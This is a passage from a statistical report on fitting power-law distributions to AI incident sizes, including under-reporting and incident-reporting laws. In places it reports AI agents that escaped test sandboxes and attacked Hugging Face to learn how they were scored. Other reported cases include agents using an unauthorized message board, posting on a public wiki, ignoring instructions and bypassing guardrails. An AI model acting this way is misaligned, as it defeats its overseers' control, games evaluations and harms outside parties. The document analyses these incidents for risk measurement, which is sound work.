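R = Σ [ln p₁(xᵢ) − ln p₂(xᵢ)].

If p₁ is the power law, a positive R favours it and a negative R favours the rival. Since R could differ from zero by chance, the analyst divides it by √n times the standard deviation of the individual terms. A result between about −2 and 2 is inconclusive. This test has its own p-value, which is read the opposite way from the bootstrap's, because a small one means that the sign of R is trustworthy.

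The power law is usually compared with the exponential, the lognormal and the truncated power law. The truncated power law has a density proportional to x^−α · e^−λx, which falls off faster than a pure power law beyond a size of about 1/λ. It includes the pure power law as the case λ = 0, so it always fits at least as well. It therefore needs a separate test of whether the improvement in fit is larger than one extra parameter would produce by chance.

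A curve can fit better than its alternatives and still fit poorly. For the wealth of the richest Americans, the power law did at least as well as every alternative Clauset and colleagues tried, but it failed the bootstrap test. They examined 24 datasets that earlier researchers had thought might follow power laws. Seventeen passed the bootstrap test, but the power law both fitted well and had no plausible alternative in only one, the frequency of words in *Moby Dick*.

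The lognormal is the hardest alternative to rule out because a wide one can closely resemble a power law. Using simulated binned data, Virkar and Clauset found that fewer than about 200 events were enough to decide against the power law when the data were lognormal, but about 20,000 were needed to decide in its favour when the data did follow a power law.

*Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* describes a simple test that takes the logarithms of size over threshold and divides their standard deviation by their mean. For a power law, the expected ratio is close to 1, whatever the exponent. A ratio well below 1 points to a lognormal, and one well above 1 rules out both distributions. The logarithms in the table of ten invented losses give a ratio of 1.03.

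Suppose the incident sizes in a team's record are lognormal, and its 50 tail events are the largest tenth of 500 incidents. The expected ratio is 0.87. But in samples of 50 from a true power law, chance alone moves the ratio by about 0.14 in either direction, so 0.87 would not be unusual. If the 50 events were the largest hundredth of 5,000 incidents, the expected ratio would be 0.92, which is even harder to distinguish from 1. A lognormal tail looks more like a power law the further out a team looks.

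### When the recommended procedure rejects a true power law

The procedure can also miss a plausible power law in the tail. Corral, Font and Camacho (2011), in *Non-characteristic Half-lives in Radioactive Decay*, applied it to the half-lives of 3,002 unstable nuclides, which span more than 50 powers of ten. The KS rule gave a threshold of about 30 seconds, and the p-value was zero. Yet above a threshold of nearly three years, the data were consistent with a power law of exponent α = 1.09.

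They then built simulated datasets with a true power law above the three-year threshold and real half-lives below it. In 80% of them, the procedure again returned a p-value of zero. The likely reason is that the KS distance shrinks as the number of events grows. A low threshold with many events and a slight misfit can therefore have a smaller distance than a high threshold with few events and a perfect fit. The rule then selects the low threshold, where the bootstrap test has enough events to detect the misfit and rejects the power law.

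In an alternative method developed by Corral and co-workers, the analyst computes a bootstrap p-value with each candidate threshold held fixed, then selects the lowest threshold at which the p-value exceeds 0.20. If large events also depart from the law, the analyst tries pairs of lower and upper limits and keeps the acceptable pair that spans the widest range. *Power-law size distributions in geoscience revisited* repeats the whole search on resampled data to estimate the uncertainty in both limits and in α. The paper also recommends checking that α stays level as the threshold rises, because a steady drift suggests that the curve bends and the power law is spurious.

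This method has the opposite weakness. It rejects the power law only if the fit fails at every threshold, and high thresholds leave so few events that almost any curve will pass. The 0.20 applies to each threshold separately, not to the whole search. The result means little unless the accepted range holds many events and covers several powers of ten.

The counterexample is also extreme, with an exponent barely above 1 and only 128 nuclides in the tail. It proves that a rejection can be mistaken, but not that most rejections are. A team whose record fails one procedure and passes the other should publish the threshold and exponent from each.

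### Whole numbers, rounded figures and bins

The formula for α̂ assumes that size can take any value, but counts of people hurt or accounts exposed are whole numbers, and the resulting error can be large. When Clauset and colleagues applied the formula to whole-number data with a true α of 2.5 and a threshold of 1, it gave 4.46. The estimate was too high because about three-quarters of the values in such a sample equal 1, and the logarithm of 1 adds nothing to the sum. The exact whole-number method, which requires solving an equation numerically, gave 2.49. *A practical recipe to fit discrete power-law distributions* (Corral, Deluca and Ferrer-i-Cancho, 2012) explains this method step by step, along with a whole-number version of the alternative threshold rule.

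A shortcut is to replace xmin in the formula with xmin − ½, which is accurate to about 1% once the threshold is 6 or more. Without the correction, the threshold has to be around 100 for the same accuracy. The shortcut works because it treats a recorded 6 as anything from 5.5 to 6.5. The same applies to rounded dollar amounts. If staff record losses to the nearest $1,000, a recorded $10,000 could be as little as $9,500, so the threshold in the formula should be $9,500.

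Many records give only ranges, such as $1,000 to $10,000. If each bin is c times as wide as the one before, and m is the average number of bins by which tail events lie above the lowest bin, the formula of Virkar and Clauset reduces to

α̂ = 1 + log_c(1 + 1/m).

The invented record from the start of this report had 1,000, 100, 10 and 1 incidents in successive tenfold bands. The average is m = (100 + 2·10 + 3·1)/1,111 = 0.111, which gives α̂ = 2.00. The standard error is 0.037, compared with 0.030 if the exact losses were known, so binning discards about a third of the information. The share discarded is greater for steeper slopes. When α is above 3, tenfold bins can require nearly eight times as many events as twofold bins for the same accuracy. The bins must also have known limits in some unit, which the levels of a five-point severity scale lack.

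Coarse bins can also hide a bad fit. For California earthquakes, the exact intensities gave α = 1.64 and a p-value of zero. When Virkar and Clauset sorted the same earthquakes into bins that each spanned a factor of ten, the exponent rose to 1.82 and the p-value to 0.18, so the test no longer rejected the power law. They found strong support for a power law in none of the twelve binned datasets they analysed.

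### Incidents that are not independent

All these formulas assume that event sizes are independent of one another. AI incidents will often break this assumption, because one faulty update can cause the same failure for many customers.

If 50 tail events come from ten faults, each of which produced five losses of about the same size, the record holds roughly ten independent pieces of information. With α̂ = 2.5, the standard error is then about 0.47 rather than 0.21. The bootstrap test is also wrong, because it simulates independent events. The real record will be more clustered than the simulated ones, so the test may reject a true power law.

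Hydrologists and others who study extremes face the same problem with storms that last several days. Belzile and Davison note that early practice kept only the largest value in each cluster. For AI incidents, that would mean keeping only the largest incident from each fault. A team could instead add up the losses from each fault, which may suit an insurer better. These two methods measure different quantities, so their slopes can differ. A team could also keep every incident but resample whole faults when estimating the error, which leaves the slope unchanged and widens its confidence interval.

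### What a published fit has to state

Without the details below, a reader can't tell a sound exponent from an artefact. The example is the terrorism data from Clauset and colleagues.

| What a reader needs | Example |
|---|---|
| Unit of size, period and number of events | Deaths per attack, February 1968 to June 2006, 9,101 attacks |
| Tail threshold, how the analyst chose it, and its error | 12 ± 4 deaths, by smallest KS distance |
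| Number of tail events and the range they cover | 547 attacks of up to 2,749 deaths, about 2.4 powers of ten |
| Exponent, its convention, the fitting method and the error | α = 2.4 ± 0.2, density form, maximum likelihood for whole numbers |
| Goodness of fit, with every simulated record refitted | p = 0.68 |
| Comparisons with rivals, including inconclusive ones | Exponential ruled out; lognormal and truncated power law still possible |

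An AI incident record also needs to state any rounding or binning of the sizes and the rule for deciding when several reports count as one event. Publishing the sizes themselves, each labeled with the fault behind it, would be even better because readers could then try other thresholds and curves.

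## What can serve as the size of an AI incident

Fitting a slope requires a list of sizes. AI incidents have no agreed equivalent of a wildfire's burned area, so an analyst has to choose a measure, and each measure has its own slope.

Suppose the number of accounts exposed in data leaks follows a power law with α = 2, and the cost of a leak grows as the number of accounts to the power 0.7, because large clean-ups are cheaper per account. Costs then also follow a power law, but with an exceedance slope of −1/0.7, so α = 2.43. Leaks that expose ten times as many accounts are 10 times rarer, while leaks that cost ten times as much are 27 times rarer. Using the slope fitted to one measure for the other would therefore give wrong results even with perfect data.

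### What the public records contain

Editors compile the AI Incident Database by hand from news stories, court cases and company disclosures. The OECD monitor uses software to collect incidents from news articles. The third main record, the AI Incident Tracker, takes its incidents from the AI Incident Database. According to MIT's *Harm Taxonomy*, a language model reads the reports and grades the harm.

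| Record | Entries in 2026 | Severity field |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1697 and report numbers up to 7977 (September) | No grade in the basic entry, which gives the number of reports |
| OECD monitor | About 17,100 incidents and hazards (August) | A category |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | 1,498 incidents (June) | Five grades for each of 13 kinds of harm |

The OECD's severity field can be too coarse to measure an incident's size. *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), its entry for one of the year's most widely reported incidents, gives the severity only as "AI incident". The tracker's grades are more informative, but they cover the same events as the AI Incident Database, so the two can't serve as independent samples.

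### Deaths, money, people and machines

Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists 148 incidents that the AI Incident Database added between May and July. In one, scammers used a fake image of a lost puppy to trick a Florida couple into paying a vet's fee. In another, a US strike reportedly guided by an AI targeting system hit an Iranian primary school and killed people. Each is one entry, so any difference in size has to come from a measure the analyst adds.

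Deaths have a clear unit, and ten deaths are ten times one death. But most AI incidents kill nobody, and since zero has no logarithm, those incidents can't be shown on a logarithmic plot. Deaths can also be hard to attribute, as in several entries about killings or suicides in which a chatbot allegedly played some part. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton et al., 2024) points out that causation here means the harm would not have happened without the AI system, which may be impossible to establish.

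At least seven of the 148 titles give an amount of money, and the amounts range widely, from about $2,000 lost to a voice-cloning scam to $75 million in proceeds of scam networks linked to one platform. But these amounts measure different things, since the smallest is one victim's loss and the largest is what a whole criminal business took in. A dollar scale also leaves out much of the harm from a wrongful arrest or a fake sexual image.

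Measuring size by the number of people affected includes harms that have no price, but it counts every person equally. In one entry, Discord's moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which makes the incident far larger by headcount than a fatal shooting. Paeth and colleagues add that the number of people harmed is often unknown. The tracker has fields for numbers of people, and where these are filled in, they would be better than its grades for fitting a slope.

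For security incidents, investigators can count compromised systems from logs, but this count gives a server that holds test files the same weight as one that holds the passwords to everything else. The agents involved are also easy to count, but their number measures the size of the cause rather than of the harm. It also depends on how the operator divides the work, since one long run could often do the same work as a hundred short ones.

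### Why severity grades have no exponent

The tracker's grades, from negligible to catastrophic, rank incidents but don't measure the gaps between them, which are needed to calculate a slope. In the data behind *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, 1,166 of the 1,498 incidents have a rating of 1 for direct financial harm and ten have a rating of 5. If the ratings themselves are used as sizes, a line through those two counts gives α = 3.0. If each grade stands for ten times as much harm as the one below, the same counts give α = 1.5, and if it stands for a hundred times as much, α = 1.3. Losses ten times larger would be about 90 times rarer in the first case and only twice as rare in the last, and the data don't show which case is right.

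The scale also measures size poorly at both ends. "Negligible" includes incidents with no reported harm of that kind, so many of the 1,166 may have a true size of zero. An event a thousand times worse than the first catastrophic one would receive the same grade, so the scale cannot distinguish sizes in the part of the tail that a safety team most wants to see.

Combining the kinds of harm into a single grade doesn't give a consistent measure of size. The tracker lets users sort incidents by their highest grade in any category, but it has grown from ten categories to 13. A new category can raise an incident's highest grade but can't lower it, so severity could appear to increase just because the tracker added categories.

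*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids*, published in September 2026, aims to use the grades only as ranks. It covers ten kinds of harm, each rated for direct harm, indirect harm and harm inferred from the description, for a total of 44,940 ratings. The study first computes a score called AIH for each kind of harm by ordering the incidents from lowest to highest rating, plotting the cumulative share of incidents against rank, and taking the area under the curve. Direct harm from malicious content scored highest, at 0.359, and direct environmental harm scored lowest, at 0.250.

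This score still treats ranks as quantities to some extent. Because the six ranks (0 to 5) are evenly spaced on the vertical axis, the area equals (average rating + ½)/6. If every incident were rated 1, the score would be 0.25, almost the published value for environmental harm. The score is therefore a rescaled average rating, and an average treats the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5.

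The study's main method avoids this. For each kind of harm, it counts the incidents at each of the five positive grades, separately for direct, indirect and inferred harm. It then measures how uneven the counts are with versions of the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. But the Gini formulas would give the same result if someone shuffled the grades, so they ignore the order as well as the gaps. Environmental harm comes first on the main index, at 0.461. The index would be 0.462 if every incident had the same grade, so environmental harm ranks first because almost all of its ratings are 1. The study warns that a high value does not mean greater severity. It also suggests that the top categories may warrant closer examination when setting priorities, but the numbers give little support for that.

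Ranks support simpler statements, such as the share of incidents graded 4 or 5, but they can't be extrapolated to events beyond the top grade.

### An exponent for press coverage

In *RiskNet*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2026) measure the size of an AI incident by the number of news reports about it. They used keyword filters and a language model to find 264,776 reports of specific incidents among about 683 million news records. Software then grouped these reports into 54,386 clusters, each meant to be one event. About 30% of the clusters had a single report, the average had 4.87, and the largest had 151. A power law fitted to the tail of the distribution of cluster sizes gave an exponent of about 2.53.

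The paper gives no tail threshold, error or test against other curves. It also doesn't make clear whether 2.53 is the exponent of the density or the slope of the cumulative plot that shows the fit. If it is the slope, α in the density form used here would be 3.53. Clusters ten times larger would be about 34 times rarer if 2.53 is the density exponent, and about 340 times rarer if it is the cumulative slope.

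On either reading, there are fewer very large clusters than a power law predicts. About 1,900 clusters have more than 20 reports. If the power law held above that size, about 90 of them would have more than 151 reports at α = 2.53, and about 12 would at α = 3.53, but none do. Zhang and colleagues call the distribution truncated and suggest that finite-size effects and sparse data explain its irregular end.

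The software may cause the cutoff. To save computing time, it compares each report only with the 150 closest matches from each of two searches, one on the full text and one on extracted facts such as the date and the people involved. A cluster can form only if the software links every report in it to all the others. If both searches returned the same 150 matches, the largest possible cluster would be 151 reports (the original plus its matches), which is the size of the largest cluster found.

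This is an inference from the two numbers. The searches can return different matches, which would allow up to 301 reports in a cluster, so the agreement could be a coincidence. A rerun that kept 300 matches per search would help settle it. If the largest cluster grew, the limit would have come from the software rather than from the news. Physicists run a similar test on sandpile models when they enlarge the grid to see whether the cutoff moves.

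The rule for merging reports matters even more. Zhang and colleagues first tried a looser rule, which put two reports in the same cluster if a chain of linked reports connected them. It produced one cluster of more than 260,000 reports, about 98% of the total. The stricter rule can split a single incident into several clusters, and in a test it divided 351 known incidents into 476 clusters. Large events are probably the most likely to be split because they have many more pairs of reports to match. Ten reports have 45 pairs, while 151 reports have 11,325. Splitting large events would make the tail of the size distribution steeper.

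Even a perfect fit would describe news attention rather than harm. Coverage depends on how novel an event is, who was involved and what else happened that week. Reporters also follow up already prominent stories, a rich-get-richer process that could produce a heavy tail even if every incident did the same damage. About two-thirds of the reports come from a single commercial archive of Chinese news, so the exponent also reflects what that archive covers. The exponent could help a communications office predict how often an AI failure will dominate the news, but it can't be used to estimate how often one will be destructive.

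### One break-in, many sizes

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how much the choice of measure matters. OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws, and some of the tasks were impossible. Agents stuck on them found ways out of their isolated environments and attacked Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the test was scored. The figures below come from *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an outside evaluation group; OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026); and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1604* (2026).

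| Possible measure of size | Value |
|---|---|
| Shortened links that agents created for the attack | Nearly 1 million |
| Agents that OpenAI launched in the test | Tens of thousands |
| Agents that used the unauthorized message board | About 1,200 |
| Agents that joined the attack | About 700 |
| Hugging Face servers on which agents ran code | Dozens |
| Reports in the AI Incident Database | 12 |
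| Hugging Face servers that agents fully controlled | 1 |
| Reported deaths | 0 |

The break-in would rank near the top of almost any list of AI incidents if size meant the number of agents, but it would tie with the puppy scam if size meant the number of deaths. It falls somewhere in between when measured by the number of reports in the AI Incident Database, which counts the companies' own statements as well as press coverage. The database has 12 reports on the break-in and three on a later incident in which OpenAI agents posted ChatGPT users' images on outside websites.

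The financial loss depends on which costs count. The OECD entry classifies the harm as economic and reputational but gives no amount. OpenAI delayed some of its largest training runs because of the incident, and METR's investigators used about $400,000 in free computing credits. An economist would probably count both costs, but an insurer might not. Data loss is equally hard to express as one number. OpenAI reports that the agents obtained "limited private data" and passwords for Hugging Face's databases and cloud accounts, while the OECD entry states that they stole no customer data.

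### Where one event ends

The break-in also has no obvious start or end. OpenAI's timeline begins on 12 May, when an agent in training left a note asking other agents for a missing file. It ends on 19 July, when agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's computing clusters. METR's inquiry covered only 26 June to 13 July, dates OpenAI set, and left out the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI. The AI Incident Database gives a single date, 11 July.

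Someone could reasonably count four incidents instead of one. On 4 July, heavy use by agents crashed an internal OpenAI service. On 9 July, an agent took control of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform. The attack on Hugging Face followed, and then the one on OpenAI's cluster.

In the sandpile model, an avalanche is everything that one grain sets off, which suggests counting everything that one trigger sets off as a single incident. But OpenAI launched thousands of agents within days of one another, which is like dropping many grains at once. OpenAI also wiped the message board in early July, and agents later rebuilt it. Under the avalanche rule, the rebuilt board might count as a new incident. But OpenAI found that training had rewarded similar cheating. This may have made agents more likely to try again, which would connect the periods before and after the wipe.

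Such decisions can change a slope a lot. The ten invented losses in the section on fitting gave α = 2.49. If an editor split the largest, $10,000, into two losses of $5,000, α would fall only to 2.45. If the editor instead split it into ten losses of $1,000, one for each customer, α would rise to 5.33, even though the total loss would be the same.

Editors regularly have to decide whether to count related harms as one incident or several. Paeth and colleagues describe the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. The scandal could count as one enormous incident or as one incident per family. It also has no clear end, since many of the children went into foster care. The AI Incident Database often gives each crash of a self-driving car its own number, but it can group repeated failures of one system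 as "variants" of the first reported case. The later incident with users' images has one number for 53 instances. A slope fitted to the whole database would partly reflect these counting conventions.

A team can limit the problem by choosing a grouping rule before it looks at the sizes, and by recording the smaller parts separately so that others can regroup them and check whether the slope changes.

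### Near misses

Near misses make the problem harder because their actual size is zero. For example, one early entry in the AI Incident Database concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. The OECD monitor's total of about 17,100 includes hazards, which need not be events. For example, the monitor applied the label "hazard" to an article about how people might misuse AI for espionage and disinformation.

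Near misses are useful evidence, but including them means assigning a size to harm that didn't happen. Suppose an agent gains permission to delete 100,000 patient records, and an engineer revokes it before the agent deletes any. The actual loss is zero and the worst case is 100,000 records. If the engineer thinks there was a 1% chance of deletion, the expected loss is 1,000 records. All three figures are defensible. But if a team uses worst cases for near misses and actual losses for everything else, hypothetical losses will fill the tail of the size distribution, and the fitted slope will be too flat.

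The Hugging Face break-in is also partly a near miss. OpenAI called it a "warning shot", which is a judgement about what similar agents could do next time and can't be measured from logs. A team can use logs to count the records an agent had permission to change, or the servers it could reach before someone stopped it. It is meaningful to say that one of these counts is ten times larger than another, so the team could fit a slope to them. That slope would describe access rather than harm, and the team would have to keep it separate from the slope for actual losses.

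## How selective reporting changes the slope

An incident enters a public record only if someone notices and reports it, and an editor or a program accepts the report. A billion-dollar failure will almost certainly be recorded, but the person affected by a hundred-dollar failure often doesn't report it. Any incident record is therefore a sample, and an incident's chance of being included usually depends on its size.

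### What under-reporting does to the exponent

Let r(x) be the probability that an incident of size x enters the record. If p(x) is the true density of sizes, the density in the record is proportional to r(x) · p(x).

If the reporting rate r is the same for incidents of every size, say 10%, the record holds a tenth of the incidents in each size band. Every point on the log-log plot drops by the same distance, so the slope doesn't change. Only the rate of tail events is wrong, and a single good estimate of r would correct it.

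When r rises with size as x^β, the exponent changes:

r(x) · p(x) ∝ x^β · x^−α = x^−(α−β).

The record still follows a power law, but with exponent α − β. A true α of 2.5 with β = 0.5 appears as 2.0. In the record, incidents at least 1,000 times the threshold are 1,000 times rarer than incidents at or above the threshold. They are actually about 32,000 times rarer, so the record overstates their relative frequency by a factor of about 32.

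A β of 0.5 is not extreme. If one in a thousand $1,000 incidents and every $1 billion incident became public, β would average 0.5 over that range.

A team cannot detect the error from such a record alone, because the points lie on a straight line and the power law passes the bootstrap test. With 10,000 tail events, the standard error would be 0.01, one-fiftieth of the actual error. The data determine only the difference α − β, so the team has to get β from another source.

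But r is a probability and can't exceed 1, so it has to stop rising at some size. The table is based on 100,000 invented incidents with a true α of 2.5. In this example, r rises with β = 0.5 until it reaches 100% at $1 million.

| Loss | True incidents | Share in the record | Incidents in the record |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 to $10,000 | 96,838 | 4.4% | 4,269 |
| $10,000 to $100,000 | 3,062 | 14% | 427 |
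| $100,000 to $1 million | 97 | 44% | 43 |
| $1 million or more | 3 | 100% | 3 |

Over the first three bands, the true counts fall about 32-fold from one band to the next, while the recorded counts fall tenfold. A line fitted to the recorded counts predicts 4.7 incidents of $1 million or more, against a true expectation of 3.2. The error is small because the line starts too low, since small incidents are underreported, and this nearly offsets its shallower slope. Above $1 million, where reporting is complete, the true counts keep falling at the steeper rate and the error grows. The line predicts 47 times too many incidents of $1 billion or more.

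Correcting only one of the two mistakes can make a forecast worse. Suppose the team learned from its logs that 100,000 incidents had occurred but kept using the exponent of 2.0 from the public record. It would then forecast 100 incidents of $1 million or more instead of three.

Concealment has the opposite effect. A company has more to lose from publicity about a large failure, so r may fall with size. If the true α is 2.0 and r falls as x^−0.5, the recorded incidents have an α of 2.5, and the share of them that are at least a thousand times the threshold is 32 times too low. Even if every threshold-sized incident is recorded, the missing larger ones also lower the total count, so the forecast number of incidents at least a thousand times the threshold is about 47 times too low.

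Both effects could occur in one record if small failures go unnoticed, companies settle some larger ones quietly, and nobody can hide the very largest. The plot would then bend at sizes determined by reporting rather than by how AI systems fail.

### Press coverage against a mandatory record

Self-driving cars in California offer the best available test of a press-based record. State law requires every company that tests them on public roads to report each collision within ten days and its autonomous miles once a year, with penalties for not reporting. *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* compares those collision reports with the AI Incident Database's media-based entries on autonomous vehicles from January 2019 to February 2025. The database had at most four incidents in any month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month to the state.

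The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (0.123). Shifting one series by up to six months raised the correlation to at most 0.199, which was not statistically significant, so late news reports don't explain the mismatch.

The study then used each record separately to sort the months into six phases of risk, such as "rare occurrence" or "rapid expansion". The two records put a month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, against 9.7% expected by chance. That gives a kappa of 0.062, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect. A search for abrupt changes found five in the state's record and three in the database, and only two coincided. The changes missing from the database probably included the pandemic's effect on testing and the suspension of Cruise, one of the main operators.

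These figures make the press record look somewhat worse than it is. The database had no incidents in 46 months, which put those months in a phase that never occurs in the state's record, so the two records could not agree. They agreed in about 13 of the other 39 months, compared with roughly eight expected by chance. The press series also seems to include Tesla crashes and a few incidents outside California, which the study filters out only at a later step. The paper counts 85 overlapping months, but the dates it gives span 74, so the calculation needs rechecking.

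A low correlation also doesn't prove that coverage depends on size. If the state recorded an average of eight collisions a month, with a standard deviation of five, and journalists covered 8% of them at random, the expected correlation between the monthly counts of recorded and covered collisions would be only about 0.46. The study compares monthly counts, not sizes, so it doesn't estimate β. Researchers could estimate it by matching each collision report to the database and calculating the share covered at each level of damage or injury.

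The state's mileage figures allow incidents to be compared with use, which is impossible for most AI systems. From December 2020 to November 2024, the number of incidents was flat, while incidents per million autonomous miles fell by 0.023 a month. The study cites this as evidence that growing use, rather than growing danger, accounts for the number of incidents. But the p-value for the decline is 0.274, so it could easily be due to chance.

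Coverage also shifts between topics. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts news reports into 14 themes, including child safety, cyberattacks and privacy, and finds that some gain share of coverage over time while others lose it or come and go. If journalists move from a topic where losses are usually small to one where they are usually large, the slope fitted to the whole record will flatten even if nothing else has changed.

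### What companies knew and the public did not

Company filings rarely identify specific AI incidents, so they probably fill few of the gaps in press coverage. Chincholikar and Chawla (2026), in *The AI incident disclosure shadow*, matched 307 incidents from the AI Incident Database to 21 companies listed in the United States. They searched each company's annual, quarterly and current reports to the Securities and Exchange Commission for the 12 months after the incident. The filings identified four of the 307 incidents (1.3%) and mentioned a lawsuit or other legal consequence of three more. For most of the rest, companies wrote only in general terms about the risks of that kind of technology or harm.

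The incidents that did appear had mostly affected the company's accounts or led to formal legal proceedings. Zillow reported an impact of about $304 million, and General Motors reported about $478 million for Cruise, its self-driving subsidiary. Chincholikar and Chawla stress that their result does not imply any company broke disclosure rules, which concern what matters to investors rather than what harmed the public.

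The study provides little evidence on whether severe incidents are more likely to appear in filings. Filings covered two of 42 severe incidents and four of 215 limited ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Even if severe incidents were five times as likely to appear, a study of this size would have detected the difference only 56% of the time. A record built from filings would probably favour large financial losses much more strongly than large numbers of injuries, so β depends on the measure of size as well as on the record.

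Because the study starts from incidents already in the database, it also misses any that appeared only in filings or in neither source.

In September 2026, unnamed sources told Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models had, for example, bypassed guardrails or escaped from isolated test environments (Mills 2026, in *Scoop*). The public AI Incident Database had fewer than 1,700 incidents of all kinds at the time.

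That comparison exaggerates the gap. The larger figure includes failed attempts and some tests in which staff were trying to make models misbehave, and most of the cases had caused no known harm outside the company. It also reflects how much testing was done. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test that it could not complete any other way. At that rate, 100,000 runs would produce 1,500 "incidents". Most of these cases would not appear on a plot of financial losses, but they could add many small events to a plot of, say, systems reached without permission, and make its slope much steeper.

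Such cases can take almost a year to become public. On 16 September, OpenAI described six incidents, the earliest from the previous October (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). In one, models had used an internal software repository as a message board. In another, agents had uploaded a workbook to public hosting services despite instructions to use only local files.

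Outside researchers exposed an earlier episode when they found about 17,000 posts by OpenAI agents on a dormant German wiki and reconstructed deleted pages from its edit history. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI then acknowledged it had not publicly disclosed the episode. The researchers could do this because the wiki's history was public. If the agents had written to a private server, outsiders would probably have found nothing, regardless of the scale of the activity.

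OpenAI now aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases that involve other companies will take longer. If these also tend to be large, the slope for the latest months of the record will be too steep. Press reports may have the opposite bias, because journalists may take much longer to learn of minor incidents. For autonomous vehicle incidents, the average delay in the database was 170 days. A team that fits a slope to recent incidents should leave out the last few months, or refit later to see whether the slope has changed.

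The number of known incidents also depends on how thoroughly a company searches. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs of cybersecurity evaluations and identified three incidents. In August, staff assembling transcripts for METR found a batch that the first search had missed, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, about 3,400 times as many as before. According to SecurityWeek, the company found no further cases "of comparable or greater severity".

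If the scan was reliable, its published result is reassuring about large incidents. It provides little information about smaller ones, because it covers only cases at least as severe as those already known. The count rose from three to four because staff searched more logs, not because the models behaved differently.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* notes that when OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in in July, it and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had published containment failures. Meta has since disclosed one. A ranking of companies by published incidents would therefore partly reflect how willing each company is to disclose them.

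### What the law requires companies to report

A reporting law can make a record more complete, and a minimum size for reported incidents need not distort the slope. If a law covered every loss above $1 million, a team could set its tail threshold at $1 million and fit the curve as usual. Existing laws use other criteria to decide what must be reported.

California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in that office, said the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. According to KQED, the requirement covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and excludes safety evaluations of the kind OpenAI was running. The break-in caused no reported deaths or injuries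 and fell far short of the law's standard for catastrophe, which *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does* summarizes as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A spokesperson for the office said lawmakers had not intended to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident.

These rules select incidents by location and type of harm. The law could exclude a failure that cost $100 million but hurt nobody, yet cover one that injured a single person. A plot of financial losses from California's reports would therefore have gaps that no tail threshold could remove.

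Outsiders will not be able to draw that plot because the reports are confidential. Developers and members of the public file them through a portal run by Cal OES. CalMatters (2025) reports that the public cannot obtain them through records requests, and that even the copies for legislators and the governor may have trade secrets removed. Cal OES will start producing a summary report in 2027. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

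New York's RAISE Act selects incidents by the model's developer. It defines frontier models by the money and computing power needed to train them, according to Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*. An incident caused by a small, freely available model could therefore fall outside the reporting rules, however much damage it did. Such an incident is plausible, since University of Toronto researchers showed in June 2026 that these models could power a computer worm that adapts as it spreads. Matias and Zhang also argue that the act gives some organizations an incentive to avoid reporting.

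In the European Union, companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose AI have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* points out that these reports go to regulators rather than the public, and that the agents' posts on the German wiki fit none of the categories cleanly. OpenAI notified EU authorities of the Hugging Face break-in, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The same break-in fell below California's threshold.

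Tyler Johnston, founder of the AI watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the US transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover these events". GovAI recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This would make the record much more useful for learning from failures, but it would also change the slope as soon as the new rules applied. Analysts would therefore have to fit the periods before and after separately.

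### Methods from earthquake catalogues

Seismologists have faced the same problem for decades, because small earthquakes often go undetected. On a log-log plot of a catalogue's quakes, the line flattens at small sizes, where too few instruments pick up the shaking. The size above which the line is straight is the catalogue's completeness threshold. A common shortcut is to find the magnitude with the most recorded quakes, add a small margin, and fit the slope only to quakes above that level.

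The shortcut assumes that the true distribution is straight on a log-log plot, so any flattening must come from missing events. It also assumes that nearly every event above some size is detected. Seismologists can check the second assumption because they know where their instruments are and how sensitive they are. There is no comparable network of instruments for AI incidents, and a company can keep even a large loss private.

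The shortcut fails when under-reporting is gradual. In the table of invented incidents, reporting is complete only from $1 million upward, but the recorded counts fall by a steady factor of ten from $1,000 to $1 million. An analyst would see no flattening at the low end and conclude that the record was complete from $1,000. The only sign of the true threshold would be a steeper line above $1 million, where there are just three recorded incidents.

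Earthquake detection also changes over time. In the minutes after a large quake, its vibrations mask small aftershocks, so the completeness threshold jumps and then gradually falls. Seismologists call the slope of their plots b. To deal with the changing threshold, the seismologist Nicholas van der Elst proposed the "b-positive" estimator in 2021, which uses only quakes larger than the one recorded just before. If the instruments could detect the previous quake, they could almost certainly detect a larger one moments later.

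The same idea works for any power law. Take each incident that is larger than the one before it, and divide its size by the previous size. Because a power law has the same shape above any starting point, these ratios follow a power law with the original exponent and a threshold of 1. For k such increases, the estimate is

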